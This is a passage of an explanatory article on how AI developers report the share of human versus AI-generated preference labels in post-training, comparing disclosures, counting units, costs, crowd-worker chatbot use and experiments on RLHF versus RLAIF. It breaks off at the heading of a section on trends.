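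California also has a law on training data, AB 2013. Model Republic's newsletter article *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises both the law and Anthropic. It calls the law too specific about minor matters, such as when a developer began to use a dataset, but argues that developers should still honour its spirit. PYMNTS, a business news site, compared the data disclosures of Anthropic and another company. Both disclosures mentioned human-generated and synthetic data as broad categories, and neither identified a specific dataset.

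### Why developers might withhold it

For 10 of the index's first 17 indicators, Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. This argument is stronger for some facts than for others. A rival could copy a good set of labelling instructions or approach the same vendor, but it would learn much less from a statement that people gave 30 per cent of the verdicts. A breakdown by subject, like Meta's for Llama 3, falls in between because it shows where a company is spending its money. Nvidia may have less to lose by publishing such details, since it earns most of its revenue from chips and benefits when other companies train models.

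Another possible reason is that vendor contracts ban companies from releasing the data, as Lambert describes. Such a ban can explain why a company doesn't publish its labelled pairs, but not why it doesn't publish how many there are, unless the contract covers that too. These bans are avoidable, since Nvidia released HelpSteer3, which Scale AI and Translated labelled.

Developers may also not know everything about their data vendors' work that a full disclosure would include. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked list from Surge AI, one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which Surge AI had reportedly created on its own. If so, Anthropic could have published every instruction it gave and still left out one that affected the data.

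Legal risk may also discourage disclosure, although this is an inference and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives it as a reason in these documents. Nvidia's researchers avoided GPT-4 labels for HelpSteer3 partly because OpenAI's terms can restrict their commercial use. Anthropic's terms of service similarly prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, according to its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, as quoted by a commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread. A developer that named a rival's model as its judge could be publishing evidence that it had broken such terms. It could avoid the problem by getting permission, using a permissively licensed model or describing its judge in general terms.

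## Can the stated shares be compared?

Two developers' human shares are comparable only if both counted the same thing and divided it by the same kind of total. The developers that published figures differed on both points.

### Units and totals

A developer has at least six reasonable units to choose from:

- Prompts: one prompt can yield several pairs. Ai2 could form up to six from four scored answers, so a count of prompts hides how many verdicts each one produced.
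- Pairs: this is the commonest unit in the published reports. It gives a pair that five people judged the same weight as one that a program built.
- Single judgments: this unit favours whoever votes more often on each pair. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had a language model vote 32 times on each pair, so about 106,000 pairs about helpfulness took almost 3.4 million votes.
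- Tokens: long items weigh more. Of the human-labelled datasets that Banerjee and colleagues compared, one of Anthropic's averages 180 tokens a sample and HelpSteer3 averages 1,052.
- Training steps: this unit measures how much training relied on each kind of verdict. A reward model gives new verdicts at every step of reinforcement learning, so the AI share grows for as long as training runs.
- Dollars: this unit favours the expensive labeller, which is nearly always the person.

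The total used to calculate a share matters just as much. If it covers all post-training data, it includes SFT examples, which have no preference labels. Nvidia's human share for Nemotron-4 changed by several percentage points depending on whether the total included its coding examples. If the total covers only preference data, every item has a label. The total could also be the reward model's training set.

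Statements about budgets are just as ambiguous. *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, a 2024 article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes Thomas Scialom, who led alignment on Llama 3, as saying he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. He was choosing between preferences and written examples, so the figure doesn't show whether people or models would provide the preferences.

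Developers also choose whether to count the data they collected or the data they kept. Filters rarely remove human and AI labels at the same rate, because developers drop human labels when annotators disagree or barely prefer one answer, and AI labels when a judge model gives inconsistent verdicts or a score is too low. Skywork collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Liu and colleagues then trained one experimental reward model on the kept pairs plus some of the discarded ones, whose original human or AI labels they reversed without further checks.

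### One pipeline, nine shares

Suppose a developer builds an assistant as follows. All the numbers are invented.

- It starts with 900,000 SFT examples. Models write all of them, along with every prompt and answer in the preference data.
- People judge 40,000 pairs, each from a different prompt, with three people per pair. The developer keeps the 20,000 pairs with a clear winner.
- An LLM judge compares six pairs for each of 20,000 other prompts, twice per pair with the order swapped. The developer keeps four pairs per prompt, or 80,000 in all.
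- The human-labelled pairs come from longer conversations and average 1,000 tokens. The AI-labelled pairs average 500.
- A human judgment costs $1 and an AI judgment costs 1 cent.
- A reward model learns from the 20,000 human-labelled pairs alone. The assistant then goes through 1,000 steps of DPO on all 100,000 kept pairs, and 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

| Unit | Total | Human part | Human share |
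|---|---|---|---|
| Items | All post-training data kept | 20,000 of 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Training steps | DPO and reinforcement learning | 200 of 4,000 | 5% |
| Pairs | Preference pairs kept | 20,000 of 100,000 | 20% |
| Pairs | All pairs judged | 40,000 of 160,000 | 25% |
| Single judgments | Judgments on the kept pairs | 60,000 of 220,000 | 27% |
| Tokens | Preference pairs kept | 20 million of 60 million | 33% |
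| Prompts | Prompts behind the kept pairs | 20,000 of 40,000 | 50% |
| Dollars | Cost of all judgments | $120,000 of $122,400 | 98% |
| Pairs | Reward model's training set | 20,000 of 20,000 | 100% |

The 200 steps in the second row are the human-labelled fifth of the DPO data. Every row is correct, so the developer could truthfully announce that 98 per cent of its post-training data is synthetic and that 98 per cent of its labelling budget was spent on human labelling. It could also report a human share of zero by counting only the text that people wrote.

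The choice of total can also reverse a ranking. A second developer with 50,000 human-labelled pairs out of 200,000 has a human share of 25 per cent of pairs, higher than the first developer's. If it also used 4 million SFT examples, its human share of all post-training data would be 1.2 per cent, lower than the first developer's.

### From spending to counts

A developer that discloses how it divided its budget has not disclosed how many labels each part bought. The conversion is short. Let B be the labelling budget, h the fraction of it spent on people, and c_H and c_A the costs of a human label and an AI label. Then

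human labels = hB / c_H

AI labels = (1 − h)B / c_A

Dividing the first by the second cancels B:

human labels / AI labels = [h / (1 − h)] × [c_A / c_H]

The number of human labels per AI label is the ratio of human to AI spending multiplied by the ratio of AI to human cost per label. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one on helpfulness tasks. At that ratio, a developer that spends 90 per cent of its labelling budget on people gets 9 × 1/130 = 0.069 human labels per AI label, so about 6.5 per cent of its labels are human. To get equal numbers of human and AI labels, it would have to spend 99.2 per cent of the budget on people.

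The figure of 130 depends on how Banerjee and colleagues priced both sides. They took the human cost, $1.30, from a 2022 dataset for which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour from models. That study reported crowd worker costs of at least $60,000, which Banerjee and colleagues divided by roughly 45,000 published samples. They call the result an estimate of what a developer would pay to collect similar data, and it covers only the workers' labour. The AI cost, $0.0102, covers writing the conversation and both answers as well as the 32 votes. For the whole helpfulness dataset, the votes account for $1,053 of the $1,068 total. With one vote per pair, an AI-labelled pair would cost about a twentieth of a cent.

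The table applies the 90 per cent budget to different costs. The last two rows combine Skywork's cost estimate for a human annotation with Ai2's cost of 4 cents per pair for GPT-4o labels.

| Human cost per pair | AI cost per pair | Cost ratio | AI labels per human label | Human share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $0.0102 (helpfulness, 32 votes) | 130 | 14 | 6.5% |
| $1.30 | $0.0194 (summarisation, 32 votes) | 67 | 7 | 12% |
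| $1.30 | $0.0005 (helpfulness, one vote) | about 2,800 | about 315 | 0.3% |
| $0.70 | $0.04 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 34% |
| $0.10 | $0.04 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 78% |

These rows mix prices from different tasks and years, so none describes a real developer. But they show that a developer could spend 90 per cent of its labelling budget on people and get almost any share of its labels from them.

The best-known public estimate of spending on human preference data is from Interconnects, which put Meta's spending for the final Llama 3.1 models at $10 million to $20 million or more, based on figures for Llama 2 and on rumours. At $1.30 a label, that would buy about 8 to 15 million labels. If experts did much of the work and the average price was, say, $50, it would buy 200,000 to 400,000. Readers can't calculate the number of labels without the price per label, or the human share without knowing how much Meta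 spent on AI labels.

### Is a reward model's verdict human?

In the hypothetical pipeline, the reward model was trained on human labels and then scored answers that nobody read. The human share of the training steps is 5 per cent if those scores count as AI verdicts and 80 per cent if they count as human-derived, because the second figure includes the 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Most developers that publish counts treat the verdicts of reward models trained on human labels as synthetic. Nvidia's figure of 98 per cent synthetic data holds only if the pairs ranked by its reward model count as synthetic, although that model had learned entirely from human ratings. Liu and colleagues write that the second stage of Skywork's pipeline "involves no human annotation", even though one of the reward models that filtered the pairs had learned only from human-verified pairs. In *RLTHF* (2025),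 people annotated 6 per cent of one dataset and 7 per cent of another, and a reward model refined with those annotations then relabelled both datasets in full. The paper counts only the 6 to 7 per cent as human annotation.

The field's terminology supports the other reading. The "human" in RLHF refers to the people who labelled the reward model's data, and researchers use a separate name, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, when models gave the labels. Liu and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that their reward model trained on human-verified pairs approximates the "true" human preference distribution.

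The reward model's verdicts can reasonably be called human-derived because they depend on the annotators' preferences. If the annotators had preferred shorter answers, the reward model would have scored those higher, and the assistant would have learned to write them. An LLM judge's verdicts don't depend on the developer's annotators unless the developer puts the annotators' labels in the judge's prompt, as Skywork did.

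If a reward model's verdicts count as human-derived because it learned from human labels, almost no label is synthetic. OpenAI's assistants also learned from human rankings, so GPT-4o's verdicts on Tülu 3's answers would count as human-derived too, though less directly. A reward model also makes its own mistakes, particularly on answers unlike those its annotators saw, and nobody checks them. "Human" is therefore more useful as a word for verdicts that people gave on the pair itself. The reward model's verdicts belong in a separate category, with a note on who labelled its training data.

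Some cases are hard to classify even under this rule. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Banerjee and colleagues list among their human-annotated sources, draws on Reddit. It treats a comment as preferred if it earned a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. People cast the votes, but nobody had to compare the two comments. The label therefore results from human judgments, but no person assigned it, much like the label on a pair ranked by a reward model.

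### How often do annotators use language models?

A person can also enter a model's verdict. Skywork openly allowed this, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation was more constrained than most because annotators followed a guideline for each pair, whereas annotators usually state their own preferences. Other developers forbid annotators to use models, and researchers have tried to measure how often paid workers do so anyway.

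The first estimates of how much crowd work was machine-written were high. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before ChatGPT's release, then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It marked between 33 and 46 per cent as machine-written, depending on the classification threshold. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals run from 20 to 61 per cent.

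Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the task to 168 workers on the research recruitment platform Prolific and estimated language model use at 33 to 35 per cent. They then split 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging it. Asking workers directly not to use language models, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimate from 28 to 16 per cent. Workers' own accounts were unreliable. Implausible speed or text pasted from ChatGPT identified 31 workers as having used a language model, but only 11 of them admitted it.

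Summarising is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so these studies probably show rates of AI use near the upper end for 2023. Later work found a much wider range. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and they looked only at written answers. On Prolific, asking participants not to use AI brought suspected cases to zero.

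The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched the times of their messages to 712,930 tasks they had done. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1 per cent of the tasks. About 68 per cent of the workers had used it for a task at least once, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the affected tasks. The rate did not rise over more than three years.

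This study bears most directly on preference labels because more than half of the affected tasks, or about 0.5 per cent of all tasks, involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-form answer. The 1 per cent rate may be too low, since three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers did not collect. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since every participant was a regular ChatGPT user. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks. Expert preference labelling is both, so its rate could be higher, but a vendor that trains and supervises its annotators might keep it lower. None of these studies covered the vendors that supply developers.

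AI use is harder to detect in verdicts than in text because most detectors look for a model's writing style, and a click on answer A or B has none. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests an alternative called peer prediction on two datasets of subjective labels. This method evaluates each worker's answers by how they relate to other workers' answers. It can expose simple cheating, but detecting more flexible cheating may require many verified answers to check against. Nvidia made detection a little easier for HelpSteer3 by having annotators write a short reason for each choice.

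A ban alone offers little assurance. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 that were AI-assisted even though the task instructions clearly prohibited AI. Researchers had approved and paid for all 60. Researchers also handle suspected cases inconsistently. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language model use. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded affected answers, while six kept them without special treatment.

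AI assistance can change annotators' verdicts as well as speed them up. In a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) showed some of them a language model's suggestions on subjective questions. These annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Language models then scored better against those labels, so a model's measured agreement with people can be partly a result of the suggestions those people saw.

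The error in the human share depends on which estimate of labellers' language-model use applies. In the invented pipeline, people labelled 20 per cent of the kept pairs. If language models actually decided 1 per cent of those labels, the true share is 19.8 per cent, a small difference compared with the effect of the choice of unit. If they decided a third, the true share is about 13 per cent, and if they decided 80 per cent, it is 4 per cent.

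### The reports side by side

The table lists the figures in the main reports. Where a developer gave no percentage, the figure comes from adding up the sizes of its published datasets.

| Developer and date | Wording or figure | Unit | Total | Who or what gave the verdicts | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4, June 2024 | "Over 98%" synthetic | Training items | Post-training data, including SFT | Mostly a reward model trained on human ratings | None as stated |
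| Meta, Llama 3, July 2024 | "Most of our training data is model-generated" | Not stated | Post-training data | Not covered by the statement | None |
| Meta, Llama 3, July 2024 | 2.4% human annotations | Not stated | Multilingual SFT data | No verdicts involved | None |
| Meta, 2024, estimate by Interconnects | $10 million to $20 million or more | Dollars | Preference data for the final model | People | None |
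| Shanghai AI Laboratory, InternLM2, 2024 | Up to 2.4 million pairs | Pairs | Reward model's training set | Annotators, share not stated | None |
| Ai2, Tülu 3, November 2024 | 93% labelled by GPT-4o | Pairs | DPO data kept | GPT-4o, or the way Ai2 made the pair | Phi-4 |
| Microsoft, Phi-4, December 2024 | 73% labelled by GPT-4o | Pairs | DPO data, both rounds | GPT-4o and a verifier | Tülu 3 |
| Skywork, July 2025 | Fewer than 500,000 pairs verified by people | Pairs | 26 million pairs kept | Language models, reward models and assisted annotators | Nemotron-4's reward model |
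| Skywork, July 2025 | Over 99% with model-written prompts or answers | Pairs | 40 million pairs collected | Not covered by the statement | None |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | Size given for one of three sources | Pairs | Reward model's training set | Annotators, Arena visitors, and the way Nvidia made the safety pairs | Nemotron-4's reward model, in direction only |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | No number of preference labels | None | None | People for some of Anthropic's, otherwise not stated | None |

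Nvidia's "over 98%" and Skywork's "over 99%" are the easiest figures to confuse. Nvidia's covers SFT examples and preference pairs that models made in some sense. Skywork's covers only preference pairs, and counts any pair in which a model wrote some of the text, even if a person judged the answers.

### Comparisons that hold

A few of the stated shares can be compared. Tülu 3 and Phi-4 are the closest match, since Ai2 and Microsoft both published the sizes of their DPO datasets. GPT-4o labelled 93 per cent of the pairs for Tülu 3 and 73 per cent for Phi-4. Most of that gap comes from Phi-4's pairs of single tokens, which a verifier labelled. GPT-4o labelled about 94 per cent of Phi-4's pairs of longer answers, almost the same share as for Tülu 3.

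Upper limits on the human-labelled share can also be compared across the DPO data of three models from 2024. People directly labelled at most about 6 per cent of Nemotron-4's pairs, at most 4 per cent of Phi-4's and none of Tülu 3's.

People labelled all of the data behind Nemotron-4's reward model and checked at most 1.9 per cent of the data behind Skywork's. This gap is too large for a different unit of counting to reverse. Counting individual judgments would widen it, because several language models voted on many of Skywork's pairs. Nvidia's reward models can also be compared over time. Between Nemotron-4 and Nemotron 3 Nano, the number of human-labelled items at least quadrupled while the human share fell.

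A developer could make its figures comparable with others' by publishing:

- the number of preference pairs it trained on, divided by whether a person, an LLM judge, a reward model, a verifier or a construction rule decided the label;
- the number of judgments per pair and the number of pairs it discarded, for each of those groups;
- the same breakdown for the data that trained any reward model it used;
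- whether annotators could consult a language model or saw its verdict first, and how often they overruled it;
- which training stage used each dataset, and how many further verdicts models gave during reinforcement learning.

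## Does it change the model whether a person or a model gave the label?

The share of a developer's labels that come from people affects the finished model only if training on human labels gives different results from training on AI labels. The cleanest test uses the same prompts and answers with both sets of labels. A researcher trains one assistant on each set and has people compare the results.

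### The same answers with different labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing human-labelled pairs for summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had Google's language model PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. People ranked the resulting answers for the first two tasks, and marked each answer in harmless dialogue as harmless or harmful.

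| What the evaluators measured | SFT only | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT version's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the SFT version's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers marked harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful dialogue. AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

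Training on less accurate AI labels made the assistant only slightly worse. PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78 per cent of the summary pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model on only 63 per cent. Evaluators preferred the assistant trained on the large model's labels to the SFT version 71 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the smallest model's labels 68 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues later similarly found that relabelling with GPT-4o barely changed their assistant's scores.

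Lee and colleagues compare the model's 78 per cent agreement with human annotators to the 73 to 77 per cent agreement between people on this kind of data. The comparison favours the model, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. The experiment covered only short summaries and simple conversations, not mathematics or code.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Arena, relabelled a much larger set with a newer judge in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They took 155,577 votes by visitors to Arena, excluding ties and longer conversations, and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, choose between the same answers. It agreed with the visitor 68 per cent of the time, so it reversed about 49,600 labels.

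They trained small reward models on random samples of this data and tested how well each predicted other Arena votes on expert-level prompts. The reward model trained on 45,000 human labels did better than the one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels. Training on both sets did better than training on Gemini's labels alone, but no better than training on the human labels alone.

Driss and colleagues then let each training pair count for more or less. If ℓᵢ is the reward model's error on pair i and wᵢ is the pair's weight, training minimises

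w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ

Every weight starts at 1. After a stretch of training, the method calculates how slightly raising each weight would have changed the error on a trusted set of about 3,000 human-labelled expert pairs. It raises the weights for which this would have reduced the error, lowers the others and continues training. With learned weights, Gemini's labels came much closer to the human ones, and the mixture did best. The cheap AI labels therefore helped, but only after they were weighted using a small set of human labels.

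Driss and colleagues applied the same method to votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. They mixed 10,000 flagged votes, none of them among the 155,577, with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary votes. The flagged votes could make an unweighted reward model worse, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Weighting restored performance in almost every mixture. The weights of the flagged votes fell during training, although the method was not told which votes were flagged.

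The main comparison favours human labels because its test consists of Arena votes, so a reward model trained on Arena votes learns the taste of the people who supply the correct answers. Driss and colleagues also used a test of science, mathematics and coding pairs whose labels came from qualified annotators or from checks of correctness. The error measure is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the preferred answer, so guessing scores 0.693. A reward model trained on all 155,577 human votes scored 0.663, which corresponds to a P of only about 52 per cent. Weighting reduced the error to 0.557, a P of about 57 per cent. Without weighting, the reward model learned almost nothing from the Arena votes about which technical answers experts prefer.

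### What a fixed budget buys

AI labels are so much cheaper than human labels that a developer rarely chooses between equal numbers of each. Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labelled and synthetic pairs at equal budgets, estimating that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. They post-trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs.

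For helpfulness, the human data came from HelpSteer3, Anthropic's early preference data or the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences dataset. For summarisation, it came from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, which Lee and colleagues had also used. For the synthetic data, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B wrote the prompts and both answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B chose the better answer by majority vote. Budgets ran from $100 to $1,000, with a further $13,000 tier for human data only.

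| Budget | Human-labelled pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

An LLM judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with reference answers that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the trained model's answer.

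Most of the gains from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. At the $1,000 tier, Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra examples from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information.

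HelpSteer3 barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59 per cent with human data and 72 per cent with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate was 41 per cent before training, fell to 20 per cent after 230 human-labelled pairs, recovered at about 6,000, and reached 53 per cent with 12,000.

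The table also allows a comparison by number of pairs, since the $100 synthetic tier for helpfulness contains about as many as the $13,000 human tier. Synthetic data did better at every shared budget because it was cheap, but 10,000 human pairs from HelpSteer3 improved Llama and Qwen more than any amount of synthetic data did. Price can't explain the summarisation result in the same way, because 5,200 synthetic pairs produced most of the synthetic gain, while 10,000 human pairs produced a smaller gain.

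Neither result isolates the effect of the label, because the prompts and answers differed too. SFT also taught each model to copy the chosen answers, so a model trained on the OpenAI comparisons learned to write like summaries from a 2020 dataset, regardless of who had judged them. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of summaries but kept the answers fixed, and found no difference between human and AI labels. The gap that Banerjee and colleagues found on summarisation may therefore come mostly from the answers.

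The human datasets also differed widely from one another. All three models got worse after training on the Stanford dataset, although Banerjee and colleagues had kept only four well-structured forums and dropped the closer comparisons. Lee and colleagues had also tried this dataset and found no meaningful improvement from human or AI labels after correcting for answer length. The dataset's Reddit scores reflect jokes and visibility as well as helpfulness, and forum comments are not written like an assistant's answers.

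Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between human and AI labels, with 95 to 99 per cent going to the human ones. The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama's summaries, every mixture scored between 52 and 56 per cent, below either source alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from combining human and AI labels, and Driss and colleagues found one only after weighting the pairs.

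### Does a model judge favour models trained by models?

Banerjee and colleagues used one LLM judge to label the synthetic data and another to score the results. If the two judges share a bias, such as towards a certain tone, the test would favour assistants trained on AI labels.

Some evidence supports this worry. Microsoft's Phi-4 gained most from GPT-4o's labels on a test that a related model marked, and language models tend to favour their own writing. The summarisation judge's instructions, which made brevity a condition for winning, may also have played a part. Under them, a summary longer than the original post should lose. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, while those trained on human data averaged 213. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the shorter answers count against a length bias, since judges are known to favour long answers. That holds for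 helpfulness, but the summarisation judge was instructed to prefer short ones.

Other evidence points against judge bias. The models that wrote the synthetic data, labelled it and judged the test came from different developers, so the judge wasn't scoring its own writing or applying its own earlier verdicts. It also gave models trained on human labels the highest helpfulness win rates in two of three cases. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators and found AI labels as good as human ones, so a biased AI judge cannot explain that result.

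To check the judge, two of the paper's authors labelled 50 comparisons for each task.

| Who or what agreed | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 80% | 60% |
| The judge with the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The judge with the second person | 76% | 66% |
| The judge with a second LLM judge, on a larger sample | 84% | 66% |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But with only 50 comparisons, the true figure behind the 60 per cent could plausibly lie anywhere from 46 to 74. Overall agreement also can't rule out a bias towards models trained on synthetic data, because a judge could agree with people on three comparisons out of four and still favour those models in the fourth. A better check would compare human and model verdicts separately for assistants trained on each kind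 of data.

Researchers have not settled this question, and the choice of scorer affects every comparison here. Reward models trained on Arena votes did better when scored by Arena votes, GPT-4o's labels did better when scored by GPT-4, and synthetic data did better at every shared budget when scored by gpt-oss-20b. Lee and colleagues' result is the exception, which makes it more persuasive despite its age.

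### How much disagreement limits any label

If two people agree on only 60 per cent of summaries, it isn't clear what a correct label would be. Developers usually treat such disagreement as noise and keep the majority's choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual judgments behind two human-labelled datasets to see whether it is noise. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, annotators were divided on 39 per cent of the pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded cases with only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, they were divided on 24 per cent.

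Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One request in MultiPref was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and annotators who disagree about which is better may want different things. Instructions that tell annotators which length to prefer can reduce such disagreement, but the label then reflects the developer's policy instead of the annotators' taste.

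Disagreement also limits how well any label source can score against people. Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefers the more popular answer in every pair. Two annotators then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two people agree 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect judge, which always chose the more popular answer, would match an individual annotator only about 89 per cent of the time. If they agree 60 per cent of the time, the limit is about 72 per cent. In the check by Banerjee and colleagues, the judge's average agreement with the two people was 74 per cent on helpfulness and 72 per cent on summarisation. On these small samples, the judge has room to improve on helpfulness but is already at the limit on summarisation.

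The same calculation changes how to interpret Gemini's 68 per cent agreement with Arena votes. Arena visitors judge their own prompts, so how often they would agree with each other is unknown. If they agreed 73 per cent of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did, a judge that always chose the more popular answer would match 84 per cent of the votes, and Gemini would be choosing the more popular answer on about 77 per cent of the pairs. Most other visitors would then also have disagreed with many of the votes that Gemini reversed. This is only an illustration, because the highest possible match rate varies from pair to pair.

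Reward models trained in the usual way don't capture disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels. The average probability it gave the answer it scored higher was 79 per cent when annotators agreed on a winner and 66 per cent when most called the pair a tie. When annotators were divided, it favoured one answer about as strongly as when they agreed. LLM judges also tended to pick a clear winner on divided pairs.

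Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not a fixed bias. Driss and colleagues prove for a simple regression model that a small systematic error in the labels leaves a lasting error in the model, however many labels there are, unless training picks out the correct ones. People also disagree over taste, which is neither noise nor bias. More labels of either kind can measure that disagreement but can't remove it, and it is lost when the data records only one winner per pair.

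### What annotators' reasons add

Annotators can also explain their choices, as they did for HelpSteer3. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) used these explanations to improve the critiques that GenRMs write before their verdicts. A GenRM chooses between only two answers, so it can reach the right verdict with a poor critique, and ordinary training then rewards that critique.

Their training set had 60,000 pairs with labels, and 12,000 of them, or 20 per cent, also had human critiques. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should make. Li and colleagues trained one helper model to write such lists for new pairs and another to check the GenRM's critiques against them. If a critique gets m points right, omits u and gets e wrong, its score is

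2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If three points are right, one is missing and one is wrong, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The GenRM receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict matches the label.

Li and colleagues compared this method with training on the same labels without critiques. The method raised average accuracy on seven reward-model tests from 65.9 to 69.2 per cent for a GenRM based on Qwen3-4B, and from 67.4 to 70.3 per cent for one based on Gemma 3 12B. They also trained assistants with the GenRMs, and on AlpacaEval 2 the assistant trained with the critique-based GenRM scored 42.8, compared with 40.5 for the one trained with the label-only GenRM.

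The gain depended on extending the annotators' criteria to pairs that had no critiques. When Li and colleagues applied the bonus only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma model averaged 67.4 per cent, the same as without critiques. Two earlier methods that reduced human critiques to a single number gained at most 0.3 points over labels alone. Because the labels were the same in each comparison, the experiment shows the value of human reasons, as interpreted by a model, but doesn't show the value of human labels.

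### Where each source has done better

AI labels have done better than human labels on general chat and summarisation when the budget is small. The evidence is mainly from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a model judging the results. AI labels also did better on harmlessness in Lee and colleagues' test, where people judged the results.

Human labels have done better than AI labels at predicting the preferences of the people who gave them, such as Arena's visitors. They have also done better on helpfulness with around 10,000 pairs bought from instructed annotators, though for only two of three models. Not all human data has these advantages, and the Stanford dataset is one example that doesn't.

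Combining human and AI labels has worked when developers use them for different jobs. Miranda and others proposed in 2024 that developers send difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model. Lambert says this picture emerged once researchers tested more than chat, including reasoning. *RLTHF* later applied the idea, and Skywork gained most when its annotators worked with language models. Lambert knows of no study that measures the best balance of human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human labels as the operation grows. He adds that companies often regard human data as a major technical advantage, but no one has studied whether it gives them finer control over a product's behaviour or personality.

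## What are human raters still used for?

People tend to do a smaller share of the labelling in newer reports than in older ones, though companies should still be paying for human data if they regard it as an advantage. The smaller share could mean that developers need human labellers less, or only that different developers are now publishing figures.

### Is there a trend?

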